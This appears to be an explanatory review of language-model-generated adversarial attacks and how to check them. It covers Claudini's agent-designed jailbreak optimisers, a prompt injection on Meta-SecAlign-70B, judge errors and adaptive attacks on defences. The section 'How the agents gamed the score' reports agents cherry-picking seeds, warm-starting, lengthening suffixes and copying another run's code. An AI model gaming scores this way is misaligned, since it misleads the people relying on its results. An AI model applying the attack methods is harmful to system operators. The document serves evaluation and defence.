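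The advantage did not extend to Llama-2-7B. Claude ran 44 of its 100 experiments on that model, but its best methods did worse there than the tuned baselines. In the first version's results, one tuned method reached a test loss of 3.16 on Llama-2-7B, while v82, which had Claude's lowest training loss on Qwen2.5-7B, stayed above 4. MAC, another published method, reached 3.42 without any tuning.

### A prompt injection on a hardened model

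Making a model produce random tokens is useful for comparing optimisers but has no other practical use, so the researchers also tried the same methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material. Each of the 50 test cases had an ordinary user request and a document with a planted instruction. The attack had to make the model reply with one fixed, harmless word instead of answering the user.

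Claude's method v63 succeeded in all 50 cases, and v82 in 49. Claude had developed both methods on other models, with random targets. For every test case, the program ran a new search with full access to Meta-SecAlign's gradients, so the result shows that the algorithm transfers between models, but not that a suffix found on a small open model would work on a closed one. In a separate experiment, methods written by the agents also outperformed earlier ones against an open model that screens messages for safety.

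Two details of the test qualify the 100% result. The first version tested the methods that had set records for training loss and added v63, which had narrowly missed a record, because it did so well on Meta-SecAlign. Choosing a method by its test result inflates its score, though only slightly here, since v82 qualified on training loss alone and reached 98%. The program also fed tokens directly to the model. Panfilov and colleagues warn that some suffixes may not split back into the same tokens when written out as text. An attacker who can only type text into a document might therefore succeed less often.

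In the first version of *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues' abstract reported a 56% success rate for the best baseline. The revised abstract reports 82% for the best prior automated methods. Claude's method v63 reached 100% in both versions, so the same method's lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 18. If the revised test also had 50 cases, the gap would be nine cases, which is still too large to attribute to chance.

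Neither abstract explains the new figure of 82%. The first version already included baselines tuned with Optuna, but they were tuned for random targets on Qwen2.5-7B, and those settings may work badly on another task. For example, tuning cut ADC's test loss on Qwen2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89. The figure most likely rose because the revision included stronger baselines, either new methods or better settings. An easier test could also have raised it, and this would not show in Claude's score, which was already 100%.

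Whatever the cause, 56% was a poor estimate of what existing methods could do. Tuning often improves published methods. I-GCG's test loss on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 4.04 with its published settings to 2.24 after tuning, so any new attack compared only with the published settings would have appeared much stronger than it was. Panfilov and colleagues therefore ask researchers who propose new attacks to compare them with baselines that an agent has tuned, or to report how the same tuning affects their own method.

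The baselines also differ from the published methods. Nine of the 33 methods originally had parts designed to get past safety training, such as terms that discourage refusals, and the researchers removed most of these parts to compare only the search procedures. This is fair for the random-token test, but some of the removed parts, such as extra weight on the first word of the target, might have helped in the prompt-injection test.

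### Recombination and the library

Panfilov and colleagues say that they saw no fundamental algorithmic novelty and that Claude mainly recombined ideas from existing methods. The paper's abstracts describe the algorithms as novel, but the record of the runs supports the assessment that they mostly were not. Of the 124 versions in the random-token run, at least 87 changed only the settings of an earlier version. Claude's more original ideas were ways of escaping when a search got stuck, and these did not produce its lowest loss.

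On closer inspection, v63 seems to contribute even less. It is ADC with rescaled gradients, and its main structural change is to sum the losses of the parallel searches instead of averaging them. According to the revised paper, this has the same effect as changing the step size. ADC's standard step size is 160, averaged over 16 searches, or 10 per search. Claude's version sums the losses and uses a step size of 10, so each search moves exactly as far as in the original. The two real changes are the rescaled gradients and the smaller number of parallel searches.

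With those two changes, Claude's combination nevertheless reached a test loss of about 0.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, while Optuna got no lower than 5.24 by tuning ADC alone. Optuna could not have found the combination because it tunes one method at a time. An engineer who knew both papers could have tried it in an afternoon, but none of the 33 published methods in the comparison includes it. Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same algorithm in a separate run with different settings, which suggests that the combination is easy to find for an agent that is given both parts.

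The revision tested how much the library mattered. The best training loss was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 when the agents had only GCG to start from. The second result is worse than the 1.41 that Optuna had reached by tuning a published method. The agents still improved greatly on GCG, whose test loss on Qwen2.5-7B is 7.62 with standard settings. Even this experiment doesn't show what an agent can invent unaided, because a language model may remember published attacks from its training data.

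Panfilov and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on what research agents can do. They think the loop may have limited the agents because its smallest experiment is a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would also look at partial results and study why a method fails. This is plausible, but they did not test it. So far, agents have been good at combining and tuning methods that people invented, and much worse without those methods. That ability may be enough for testing a particular system, since the tester needs a strong attack, not an original one. However, an agent's attack may miss weaknesses that no published method exploits.

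### How the agents gamed the score

The clearest cases of reward hacking come from Claude's run against the safety-screening model. The researchers had used a single training input there to save time. Claude first made honest progress, reducing the loss from 4.97 to 1.19. After about 95 versions it ran out of improvements and started to look for ways around the rules of the comparison:

- It made the suffix longer than the fixed length, which gave the search more tokens to work with.
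- It ran the same method with many random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in a program) and wrote the luckiest one into the code. With further tuning, this lowered the loss to 0.60.
- It started each run from the finished suffix of the run before, which is called a warm start. This lowered the loss to 0.03.
- In the end, it tried every possible swap of pairs of tokens in a suffix it already had.

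The warm starts are the clearest example of what went wrong. The score was supposed to compare algorithms that start from random tokens and have equal budgets, but a chain of 50 runs, each continuing from the last, can use 50 times the reported budget. The resulting suffix might still be useful to someone who only wants to break this one model on this one input, but its low loss is not evidence that the latest version of the algorithm is better than the one before. The two groups that relied on seeds and warm starts account for 92 of the 189 versions in the run.

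Testing on held-out inputs exposed these tricks. A seed that happens to suit one input is no better than any other on the next, and a suffix fitted to one input may have little effect on others. Panfilov and colleagues report that the gaming cut training loss dramatically but was not effective in the held-out evaluation. A larger training set would have made lucky seeds harder to find.

In the random-token experiment, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that testing on held-out targets did not reveal. Its method exploited the way the search was initialised and reached a test loss of 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the best method by Opus 4.6. It would have won on test loss alone, but the researchers recognised the shortcut and excluded the method by hand. A trick in the starting point can help with every target, so testing on new targets of the same kind does not reveal it. This also weakens the argument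 for random targets, which was that only genuine optimisation could succeed on them.

An agent also copied from another concurrent run. Again, no test score could have revealed this, because copied code works as well as original code. If two agents produce the same algorithm, that is evidence that the algorithm is easy to find, but only if neither agent could see the other's work. The prompt printed in the revised paper makes such copying easy, since it directs the agent to a folder of results shared by all runs.

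The same prompt forbids an optimiser to override the test settings, and lists the suffix length, the budget, the model and the training samples. It omits the random seed and the starting suffix, though the configuration file sets both. A longer list would help, but the agent might still not follow it. The benchmark program could enforce most of these rules by setting the seed and the starting tokens, rejecting suffixes of the wrong length and erasing stored suffixes between runs. Somebody would still have to read the code of any method whose results looked too good.

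### Attacks without a ready-made loss

The agents in *Claudini* had a loss known to work, in a field with dozens of published optimisers. Agents have less of this help in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether they can break defences against altered images. Breaking a defence can require a new objective function, as it did with defensive distillation, so the agent may have to work out what to minimise as well as how to minimise it.

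The benchmark has 75 defences. Some use the code that researchers released with their papers, and others are tidier exercises in the style of a security contest. The best results were 75% on the exercises but only 21% on the real-world defences. Agents of early 2025 could thus apply the known ideas to clean code, but mostly failed on real research projects. Panfilov and colleagues present their own paper, *Claudini*, as extending these findings. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because *Claudini* removed most of the difficulties that the real-world defences pose. Its agents are also about a year newer, so the figures do not show how much of the difference comes from the easier task and how much from better models.

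*AutoRISE* and *AgenticRed*, both from 2026, search over whole attack programs instead of optimisers for one fixed loss, so the strategy of an attack can change as well as its settings. An agent also has more places to take shortcuts like those in *Claudini*, so the score and the limits on the attack have to stay outside the part that the agent can edit.

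## How do generated objectives fail, and which checks catch the failure?

An objective function can still be wrong from the start even if no agent can edit it. The mistakes range from code that crashes, which is obvious, to an attack so badly guided that its failure is mistaken for strength in the target system. *SemOPT* (2026), which covers using language models to turn word problems into code for optimisation software, makes the main distinction. It uses "syntactic error" for code that fails to run or that the solver rejects, and "semantic error" for code that runs and returns a value but does not match the stated problem.

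### Crashes, wrong signs and missing gradients

Code crashes are the easiest failure to catch. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) runs each generated reward function on made-up inputs in a sandbox, where faulty code can do no damage. If the function fails, the language model gets the error message and up to three more tries, much as in LD-Scene's debugger. The check covers only the lines that the made-up inputs reach, so if the made-up cars are always 20 metres apart, it will miss a faulty line that runs only after a collision.

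A wrong sign doesn't stop the code from running, so a tester needs a case with a known answer to find it. For example, a loss meant to cause a collision must get smaller when the adversary moves from 10 metres away to 3. If the code penalises closeness instead, the loss won't get smaller. Known answers also expose wrong units. If the request is for a collision above 50 km/h and the simulator reports speeds in metres per second, code that compares the reported speed with 50 will treat a car at 20 m/s as too slow, even though it is travelling at 72 km/h.

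Missing gradients are harder to spot because the loss itself has the right value. Take the loss d², where d is the distance to the tested car. At d = 2 its slope should be 2d = 4. A tester can measure the slope by moving d slightly in both directions, a method called finite differences:

(2.001² − 1.999²) / 0.002 = (4.004001 − 3.996001) / 0.002 = 4

The tester then compares this with the gradient that the software computes. If the generated code converted d to an ordinary number before squaring it, the software can't track how the loss depends on the car's path, so it returns a gradient of 0. The guidance then has no effect, and the traffic looks normal.

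This happens in real programs. *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that checks models built with the PyTorch library, flagged a model that rebuilt some of its parameters from a plain number with no gradient attached. That bug was one of 28 reported PyTorch problems in the test. Thirteen raised an exception, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. The tool caught the three silent bugs in the model itself but missed the other six silent bugs, which were in surrounding code that it could not check.

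A gradient check compares the slope the code computes with the slope measured from the same formula, so it doesn't show whether the formula is the right one. A loss with the wrong sign passes because both slopes have the wrong sign. The collision penalty printed in the CTG++ paper also passes, even though it is flat beyond one metre, because both slopes are 0 at 10 metres. The tester should therefore also require a nonzero slope at the distances where attacks usually start.

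These checks are needed even when the loss is falling. *Plumbline* (2026) reports 32 silent problems in language model training, at least 16 of them in runs that passed their convergence checks. In one case, some weights received eight times the correct gradient. Checks that compared each part of the training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 problems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a similar error in the training library TRL, which a contributor found only by comparing the code with a published specification. A newly generated loss has no such reference, only a sentence in ordinary language. Even for deep learning libraries, *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal test can reliably catch every silent bug, because the correct result depends on the function called, its input and the context of the call.

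### A correct formula for the wrong goal

Code can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the attack goal is a collision, and the success test counts any distance under one metre as contact. A language model writes a loss equal to the average distance from the tested car. Two candidate drives, each recorded at three moments, get these scores:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
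| Distances | 3, 3 and 3 m | 8, 0.5 and 8 m |
| Mean distance | 3 m | 5.5 m |
| Smallest distance | 3 m | 0.5 m |
| Contact | no | yes |

The mean gives car A the better score, although only car B makes contact. An optimiser that minimises the mean will produce cars that follow the tested car closely and never touch it. A program that generates both drives and keeps the one with the lower loss will discard the only collision.

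A smoothed minimum, −log(e^−d₁ + e^−d₂ + e^−d₃), ranks the drives correctly, with 1.90 for A and 0.50 for B. It also keeps the mean's advantage over the smallest distance, because all three moments contribute to its slope instead of only one.

The two drives make a good known-answer case, but only a tester who has thought of the difference between staying close and making contact would write it. An objective that uses the mean distance would pass a simpler case, with one car always near and another always far. The smallest distance also has a proxy gap. If the records are half a second apart and one car passes the other at 20 m/s, it moves 10 metres between records, so the smallest recorded distance could miss a collision.

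This problem is well known in attacks on language models. Suppose an attack is meant to make a chatbot urge daily exercise, and it uses the token-forcing loss to make the reply begin with "You should exercise". The optimiser may reduce this loss almost to zero, yet the chatbot may reply, "You should exercise caution with instructions found on web pages". In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report a real case in which their attack raised the probability of the wanted opening above 60%, but Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model from 2024, then completed the reply harmlessly. They call such an objective inconsistent. A better score on it does not necessarily mean a stronger attack, so even a perfect optimiser may produce an attack that fails.

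Their alternative scores whole replies. For an attack x, the objective is the expected reward

J(x) = E_{y ~ P(y|x)} [ R(y) ]

where y is a reply that the target system might give to x, and R(y) is a judge model's score between 0 and 1. With a perfectly calibrated judge, J(x) would be the probability that the attack works. To estimate its gradient, the researchers use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. The program collects several replies and gives each a weight equal to its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If four replies to the exercise attack score 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.73, −0.07, −0.33 and −0.33. The search then makes the first reply more likely and the rest less likely, so nobody has to guess in advance how a successful reply will begin.

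Geisler and colleagues put this objective into two existing optimisers, GCG and PGD, and left the optimisers' other settings almost unchanged. GCG swaps single tokens, and PGD adjusts weighted blends of tokens. The table gives attack success rates on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. All five target systems are small open models from 2023 and 2024.

| Target system | GCG, fixed reply | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed reply | PGD, REINFORCE |
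|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

A tester who used GCG with a fixed reply would conclude that Llama 3 8B resists about two attacks in three, but with the other objective it resists only about one in four. For a version of the same model with an added defence, changing the objective raised the attack success rate from 2% to 23%. The paper's abstract gives 50% for the defended model, but that figure isn't comparable with the 2% because it covers only requests for which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded, and the search started from those successful replies.

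In the GCG tests, the same judge supplied the reward and scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from replies that this judge misclassifies. The PGD tests used a different judge for the reward and still showed gains of 5 to 30 percentage points. The whole improvement is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's errors, though both judges came from HarmBench and may share some mistakes.

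### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

A proxy gap does the most harm when an optimiser finds and widens it. Suppose a reward function gives an adversarial car 0.1 for every step it spends within five metres of the tested car, and 10 for a collision, which ends the episode. A collision after 20 steps of pursuit earns 12. Following the tested car for 200 steps without touching it earns 20, so a well-trained attacker will follow the car instead of hitting it.

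Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. It and misreading the environment's interface were the two common faults they found in reward code from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model released in October 2025. Their main tasks were grid worlds in which an agent has to find keys, open doors or avoid lava. In the lava task, agents trained with a reward that the model wrote in a single attempt did worse than agents trained with no added reward, succeeding 38.2% of the time compared with 64.4%. Results varied widely across the ten training runs of each kind, but the gap is larger than chance would easily produce.

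After a short training run, their program flags any reward function that gives an average reward above 0.5 while the agent succeeds in under 20% of episodes. The car that only follows would trigger this check immediately. But the check needs a success test that does not depend on the reward. Wang and colleagues also found that the check raised false alarms on running tasks, which have no clear point of success.

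Claude Haiku 4.5 then used these warnings to revise its code. On one task with a key and a door, the agent's success rate reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without an added reward. Much of the benefit may come from naming the common faults. When the first prompt already described these faults and the full interface, the advantage of revision depended on the task and the model. None of six comparisons, which also covered Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

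Held-out cases catch gaming that depends on particular inputs, such as the lucky seeds in *Claudini*, but they missed GPT-5.5's shortcut in the starting point because the shortcut worked on every input.

### Judge models that make mistakes

When the success test is a judge model, its errors affect the reported attack success rate. Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed, and that the judge flags 90% of the successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the failures. In 2,000 attempts, it flags 90 of the 100 successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures. The reported success rate is therefore 185 in 2,000, or 9.25%, and just over half of the reported successes are false. False positives make up such a large share because failures are 19 times as common as successes.

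Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical statistics:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, the right answer. The tester has to estimate both error rates from a human-labelled sample. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels narrow the uncertainty to ten percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. If the sensitivity is 55% and the false-alarm rate is 50%, the formula divides by 0.05, so a one-point error in the flagged rate shifts the result by 20 points.

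For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from four open models under five methods of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four specialised safety judges did only slightly better than chance. The judge in *SIRAJ* agreed with human labels far more often.

The sample explains part of the difference. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so accuracy over all replies would be higher. Flagged replies are still the right ones to examine for deciding how many reported successes are real. The paper counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises. If so, nearly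 four in five flagged replies were false alarms.

Agreement among several judges didn't help much, because the judges made many of the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. On replies that all the other judges had misread, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%.

Judges also miss real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that handle customers' transactions in multi-turn conversations, and its judge detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a failure rate of zero from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate.

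### Why searching against a judge makes it worse

When an attack makes many attempts, a single false alarm is enough for it to be counted as successful. If the false-alarm rate is 5% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in ten failed attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. Against one small model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the methods before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

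An optimiser that receives the judge's score makes this problem worse, because it searches for replies that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the search raises the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 5% to 30%, while real successes stay at 5%. The judge then flags 33% of attempts, and 86% of those flags are false alarms. If the tester still corrects with the old error rates, the estimated success rate is (0.33 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 33%, instead of the real 5%. The tester needs error rates measured on a labelled sample of the optimised attacks.

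In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find such errors in reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a reply. The language model was trained to write replies that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. Against three leading reward models, over 80% of the attacks produced a poor reply with a high score. Some of these replies had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

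The more the two reward models disagreed about one of these unusual replies, the worse the reply tended to be (a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and quality). For ordinary replies, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality (−0.05). A tester can therefore have a person check replies on which the models strongly disagree, but agreement does not prove that a reply is good.

The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* included the GCG version of REINFORCE. Given one harmful and one harmless reply from Llama 3.1 8B under this attack, a judge called JailJudge scored the harmful one higher only 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With ordinary GCG, the figure was 64%. The drop is consistent with the optimiser having found replies that judges score incorrectly, but one judge and one target system are weak evidence.

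When the failure is an action, a program can check what happened instead of relying on the judge. Microsoft Research's *RedCodeAgent* tests agents that write and run code. If the attack goal is to delete a file in a sandbox, the success test checks whether the file is gone. By this measure, prompts optimised with GCG succeeded in 54.69% of cases and unaltered prompts in 55.46%. Three other prompt optimisers had lower success rates than GCG. According to Microsoft Research, this is because an agent that does not refuse must still write code that works, and the older optimisers do nothing to ensure that. However, an execution-based check detects only the effects its author listed, and it does not show whether the user had authorised them.

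### Weak attacks that make a target look strong

All the failures described so far leave evidence in the objective, its code or the flagged attempts. A weak attack leaves only a low success rate, which a robust target system would also produce. Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem years before language models wrote objectives.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. Some included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others changed the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. Others used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient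 shrank to nothing or grew without limit.

Each problem has a remedy. The attacker can replace a missing gradient with the gradient of a smooth approximation, average the gradient over many random changes, or rewrite the optimisation problem so that the long chain drops out. Athalye and colleagues used these methods to defeat six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

They also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious: an attack with access to gradients does no better than one without, many small steps do no better than one large step, or random guessing finds failures that a guided search misses. The success rate should also rise as larger changes to the image are allowed, and it should reach 100% when changes are unlimited, because the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

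Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of advice into six automatic tests:

| Indicator | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or causes an error | A step has no usable slope | Use a smooth approximation |
| Tiny changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more | The defence is random or noisy | Average over many samples |
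| The last attempt fails, but an earlier one succeeded | The program returns the wrong attempt | Keep the best attempt |
| The loss is still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | The search stopped too early | Take more or larger steps |
| The attack fools a stand-in but not the target system | The loss ignores part of the defence | Adapt the loss |
| An attack without limits fails | The search is stuck | Change the loss |

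When Pintor and colleagues applied the remedies, the share of images that one defence classified correctly under attack fell from 67% to 9%. For another defence, it fell from 48% to 0% when they raised only the number of attack steps, from 10 to 100. Defensive distillation triggered the indicators for a missing gradient and for an attack that fails even without limits, and its accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%. They found changing the loss the hardest remedy to automate, and it is the one that a language model might supply.

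Two of the indicators are easy to apply to generated objectives in driving. First, a tester can let the adversary leave the road and accelerate without limit. Any working collision loss should then produce a collision, so if none occurs, the problem is in the loss or the search rather than the tested car avoiding collisions well. Second, the tester can apply the success test to every candidate instead of only the one with the lowest loss. In the mean-distance example, this would catch car B's collision.

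Passing all six tests does not show that the target system is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare these tests to software tests, which find known kinds of bug but cannot rule out others.

### Which check to use

No single check covers the whole range, and the cheap ones catch the failures that are easiest to see anyway:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test in a sandbox | Crashes | Any error in code that runs |
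| Known-answer cases | Wrong signs, wrong units, some wrong goals | Distinctions the tester did not think of |
| Gradient check | Cut or miscalculated gradients | A wrong formula with a correct slope |
| Separate success test | Gaming, high scores without success | A misreading of the goal that it shares with the objective |
| Execution-based check | False claims by the target system, errors by a judge | Effects that nobody listed |
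| Held-out cases | Tricks that fit particular inputs | Tricks that work on every input |
| Attack without limits | A broken loss or a stuck search | Weaknesses that appear only under realistic limits |
| Human review | Wrong goals, errors by a judge | Rare failures outside the sample |

Of these checks, only human review lets someone question the attack goal itself, but people also make mistakes about objectives. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 83% of experts chose a valid reward function for easy tasks, but only 47% designed an effective one when the task had several objectives.

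People can also struggle to judge whether an attack succeeded. In an audit for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies and settled their disagreements, but 108 replies were still classed as ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human verdict on 103 of the 132 clear ones. The audit deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so these proportions overstate the difficulty of judging ordinary replies. They still suggest that a success test needs a rule for partial success before anyone counts successes.

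Reviewers can best use their time by reading a random sample of both flagged and rejected attempts. Reading flagged attempts reveals false alarms, but any failures that a judge or a badly written test missed are among the rejected attempts.

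## What can generated attacks show about the system under test?

After checking the objective, the judge and the flagged attempts, a tester has a set of real failures. One failure is enough to prove that a planner can steer a car into a cyclist. The tester needs more evidence to claim that one planner is safer than another, that training on the failures improved a planner, or that a defence works.

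### Finding failures

A single valid failure proves that the system can fail in that way. The failure is valid only if the attack stayed within its set limits and the outcome actually matches the attack goal. The proof covers only the version, settings and simulator that the tester used. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise many uses of attack success rates but exempt this kind of proof, which they call an "existence proof", because it makes no claim about frequency.

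A search's success rate also does not measure how often a failure would happen in real use. The adversary in *LD-Scene* hit the tested car in about 40% of scenarios, but a loss function was steering it towards that car. The rate would be the same however often such manoeuvres happen on real roads. A tester can correct for this only by knowing how much more often the search produces each scenario than real traffic does, and weighting each crash accordingly (importance sampling). For example, a crash in a scenario that the search produces 1,000 times too often would count as a thousandth of a crash. Searches that follow a gradient do not usually provide these ratios.

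Finding no failures is informative if the tester draws the trials at random and independently from the situations of interest. A system that fails in 1% of those situations has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 trials in a row. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The same count from a directed search gives no such bound. Suppose a planner fails at 5% of junctions, always because of a cyclist, and the search changes only the paths of other cars. The search could make 300 or even 300,000 attempts without finding the failure. Each attempt also builds on the last, so 300 attempts may be small variations on one idea.

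### Comparing systems or versions

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Their main example uses results on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, for which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack's rate was based on 392 replies to each request, with a success counted if the most promising reply passed the judge. GCG's rate was based on one reply per request.

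If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. Repetition can also distinguish two systems that look identical after one attempt. Suppose one system always fails on two goals out of ten and never on the others, while another fails on each goal in 20% of attempts. After one attempt per goal, both systems have failed on 20% of goals. After 50 attempts per goal, the first has still failed on 20%, but the second has failed on almost 100%.

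Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in their own tests of Llama 2 7B. Repeating each unaltered request 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied replies, succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, as scored by a slightly different judge. A tester who allows many attempts should therefore include plain repetition as a baseline.

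The judge's errors can also make one system look better than another that fails equally often. In an example from the same paper, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The reported failure rates are still 46% and 60% if the judge flags 76% of the first system's failures and 90% of the second's, and wrongly flags 16% and 30% of their acceptable replies. Testers therefore need the judge's error rates for each system separately.

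What a success rate shows also depends on whether the provider's policy prohibits the attack goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier benchmark had classed as prohibited political activity, a category with reported success rates above 80%. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers all ten may therefore break the policy only once.

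To compare two versions of a system, the tester should run a new search for attacks on each, with the same budget. An attack optimised against the old version may fail on the new one only because it was fitted to details that have since changed. The tester should also run the old attacks on the new version to check whether the known failures are gone.

### Producing training data

Failures can also be used for training. In *LLM-attacker*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) used generated traffic to train a driving policy. In a busy recorded scene, most vehicles are badly placed to hit the tested car, so the choice of adversary matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, writes a function that picks one or more vehicles as attackers. The function only selects the attackers, so it is not a loss or a reward.

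The language model improves the function in rounds, much as GPT-4 revised reward code in Eureka. It receives the current and previous versions with their attack success rates and suggests changes, and another call to the model rewrites the code. The program tries up to a fixed number of rewrites on a small set of scenarios and moves on as soon as one beats the current function. If the success rate is already high, the model may at first adjust only the weights in the function, because larger changes could ruin it. Three searches averaged 4.4 hours, and all ended with success rates of at least 83%.

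A traffic forecasting model then proposes likely paths for each attacker. The program chooses the path with the highest value of

P(attacker's path) × P(tested car's path) × P(collision given both paths)

so it prefers a plausible path to an equally dangerous but odd one. During training, the tested car's path comes from its own recent drives, and the attacks therefore change as the policy learns.

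Mei and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning in the MetaDrive simulator, using 385 scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic and keeping another 100 for testing. They compared it with a policy trained on the recordings alone and with one trained with attackers picked by an existing hand-written formula for the danger each moving vehicle poses. The table gives crash rates on the test scenes, and its last column shows the share of the route completed in unaltered traffic.

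| Training scenes | Crashes, unaltered traffic | Crashes, one attacker | Crashes, two attackers | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 22.61% | 40.25% | 45.07% | 74.48% |
| With two attackers, hand-written formula | 19.50% | 31.10% | 37.36% | 61.93% |
| With one attacker, generated function | 13.28% | 22.78% | 29.87% | 78.61% |
| With two attackers, generated function | 8.81% | 18.00% | 23.79% | 75.37% |

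Training with two attackers chosen by the generated function cut crashes by about half or more in every test. The result in unaltered traffic is the best evidence, because the generator had no part in those test scenes. The policy also completed as much of its route as the one trained on recordings, so it did not avoid crashes just by stopping. In the tests with attackers, the generated function chose the attackers in both training and testing, so those results may partly reflect the policy's familiarity with that function's choices.

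The advantage over the hand-written formula is harder to explain. Against an already trained policy, two attackers caused a crash in 50.83% of scenes when the generated function chose them and in 44.58% when the formula did. Despite this modest gap, the policy trained with the formula crashed more than twice as often in unaltered traffic as the one trained with the generated function. Each method had only three training runs, so some of the difference may be chance. Mei and colleagues also tested only one kind of policy in one simulator, and even the best policy crashed in nearly one unaltered scene in eleven. The experiment shows that generated attacks can improve a weak policy in simulation, but it provides little evidence about their value for a car that is ready for the road.

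In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University repeated a cycle of text attacks and repairs. They trained a small Llama 3 model to refuse the attacks that had worked, then retrained the attacker on the repaired model. The attack success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% after one round and to 39.4% after two. The repairs helped, but mostly against the attacks already found. A claim that training on generated attacks has made a system more robust therefore requires tests with newly generated attacks and with ordinary tasks.

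### Testing a claimed defence

A claim that a defence works covers attacks nobody has tried yet, so old attacks are poor evidence for it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts old attacks as a baseline but notes that they miss what a well-resourced attacker can do after learning how the defence works. Testing the claim requires an adaptive attack, which is designed around the defence. If a detector screens incoming text, for instance, the attack's objective function has to reward getting past the detector as well as changing the target system's behaviour.

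*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this principle to 12 published defences for language models. The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising attempts, and attacks written by people. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They gave it plenty of computing time because they wanted to know whether the defence could be broken, not how much effort that took.

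In their original evaluations, most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that change the prompt to emphasise the user's request had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the evolutionary search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Three detectors of planted instructions also failed against over 90% of attacks, and a fourth failed against 71%. In these tests, the search received the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see.

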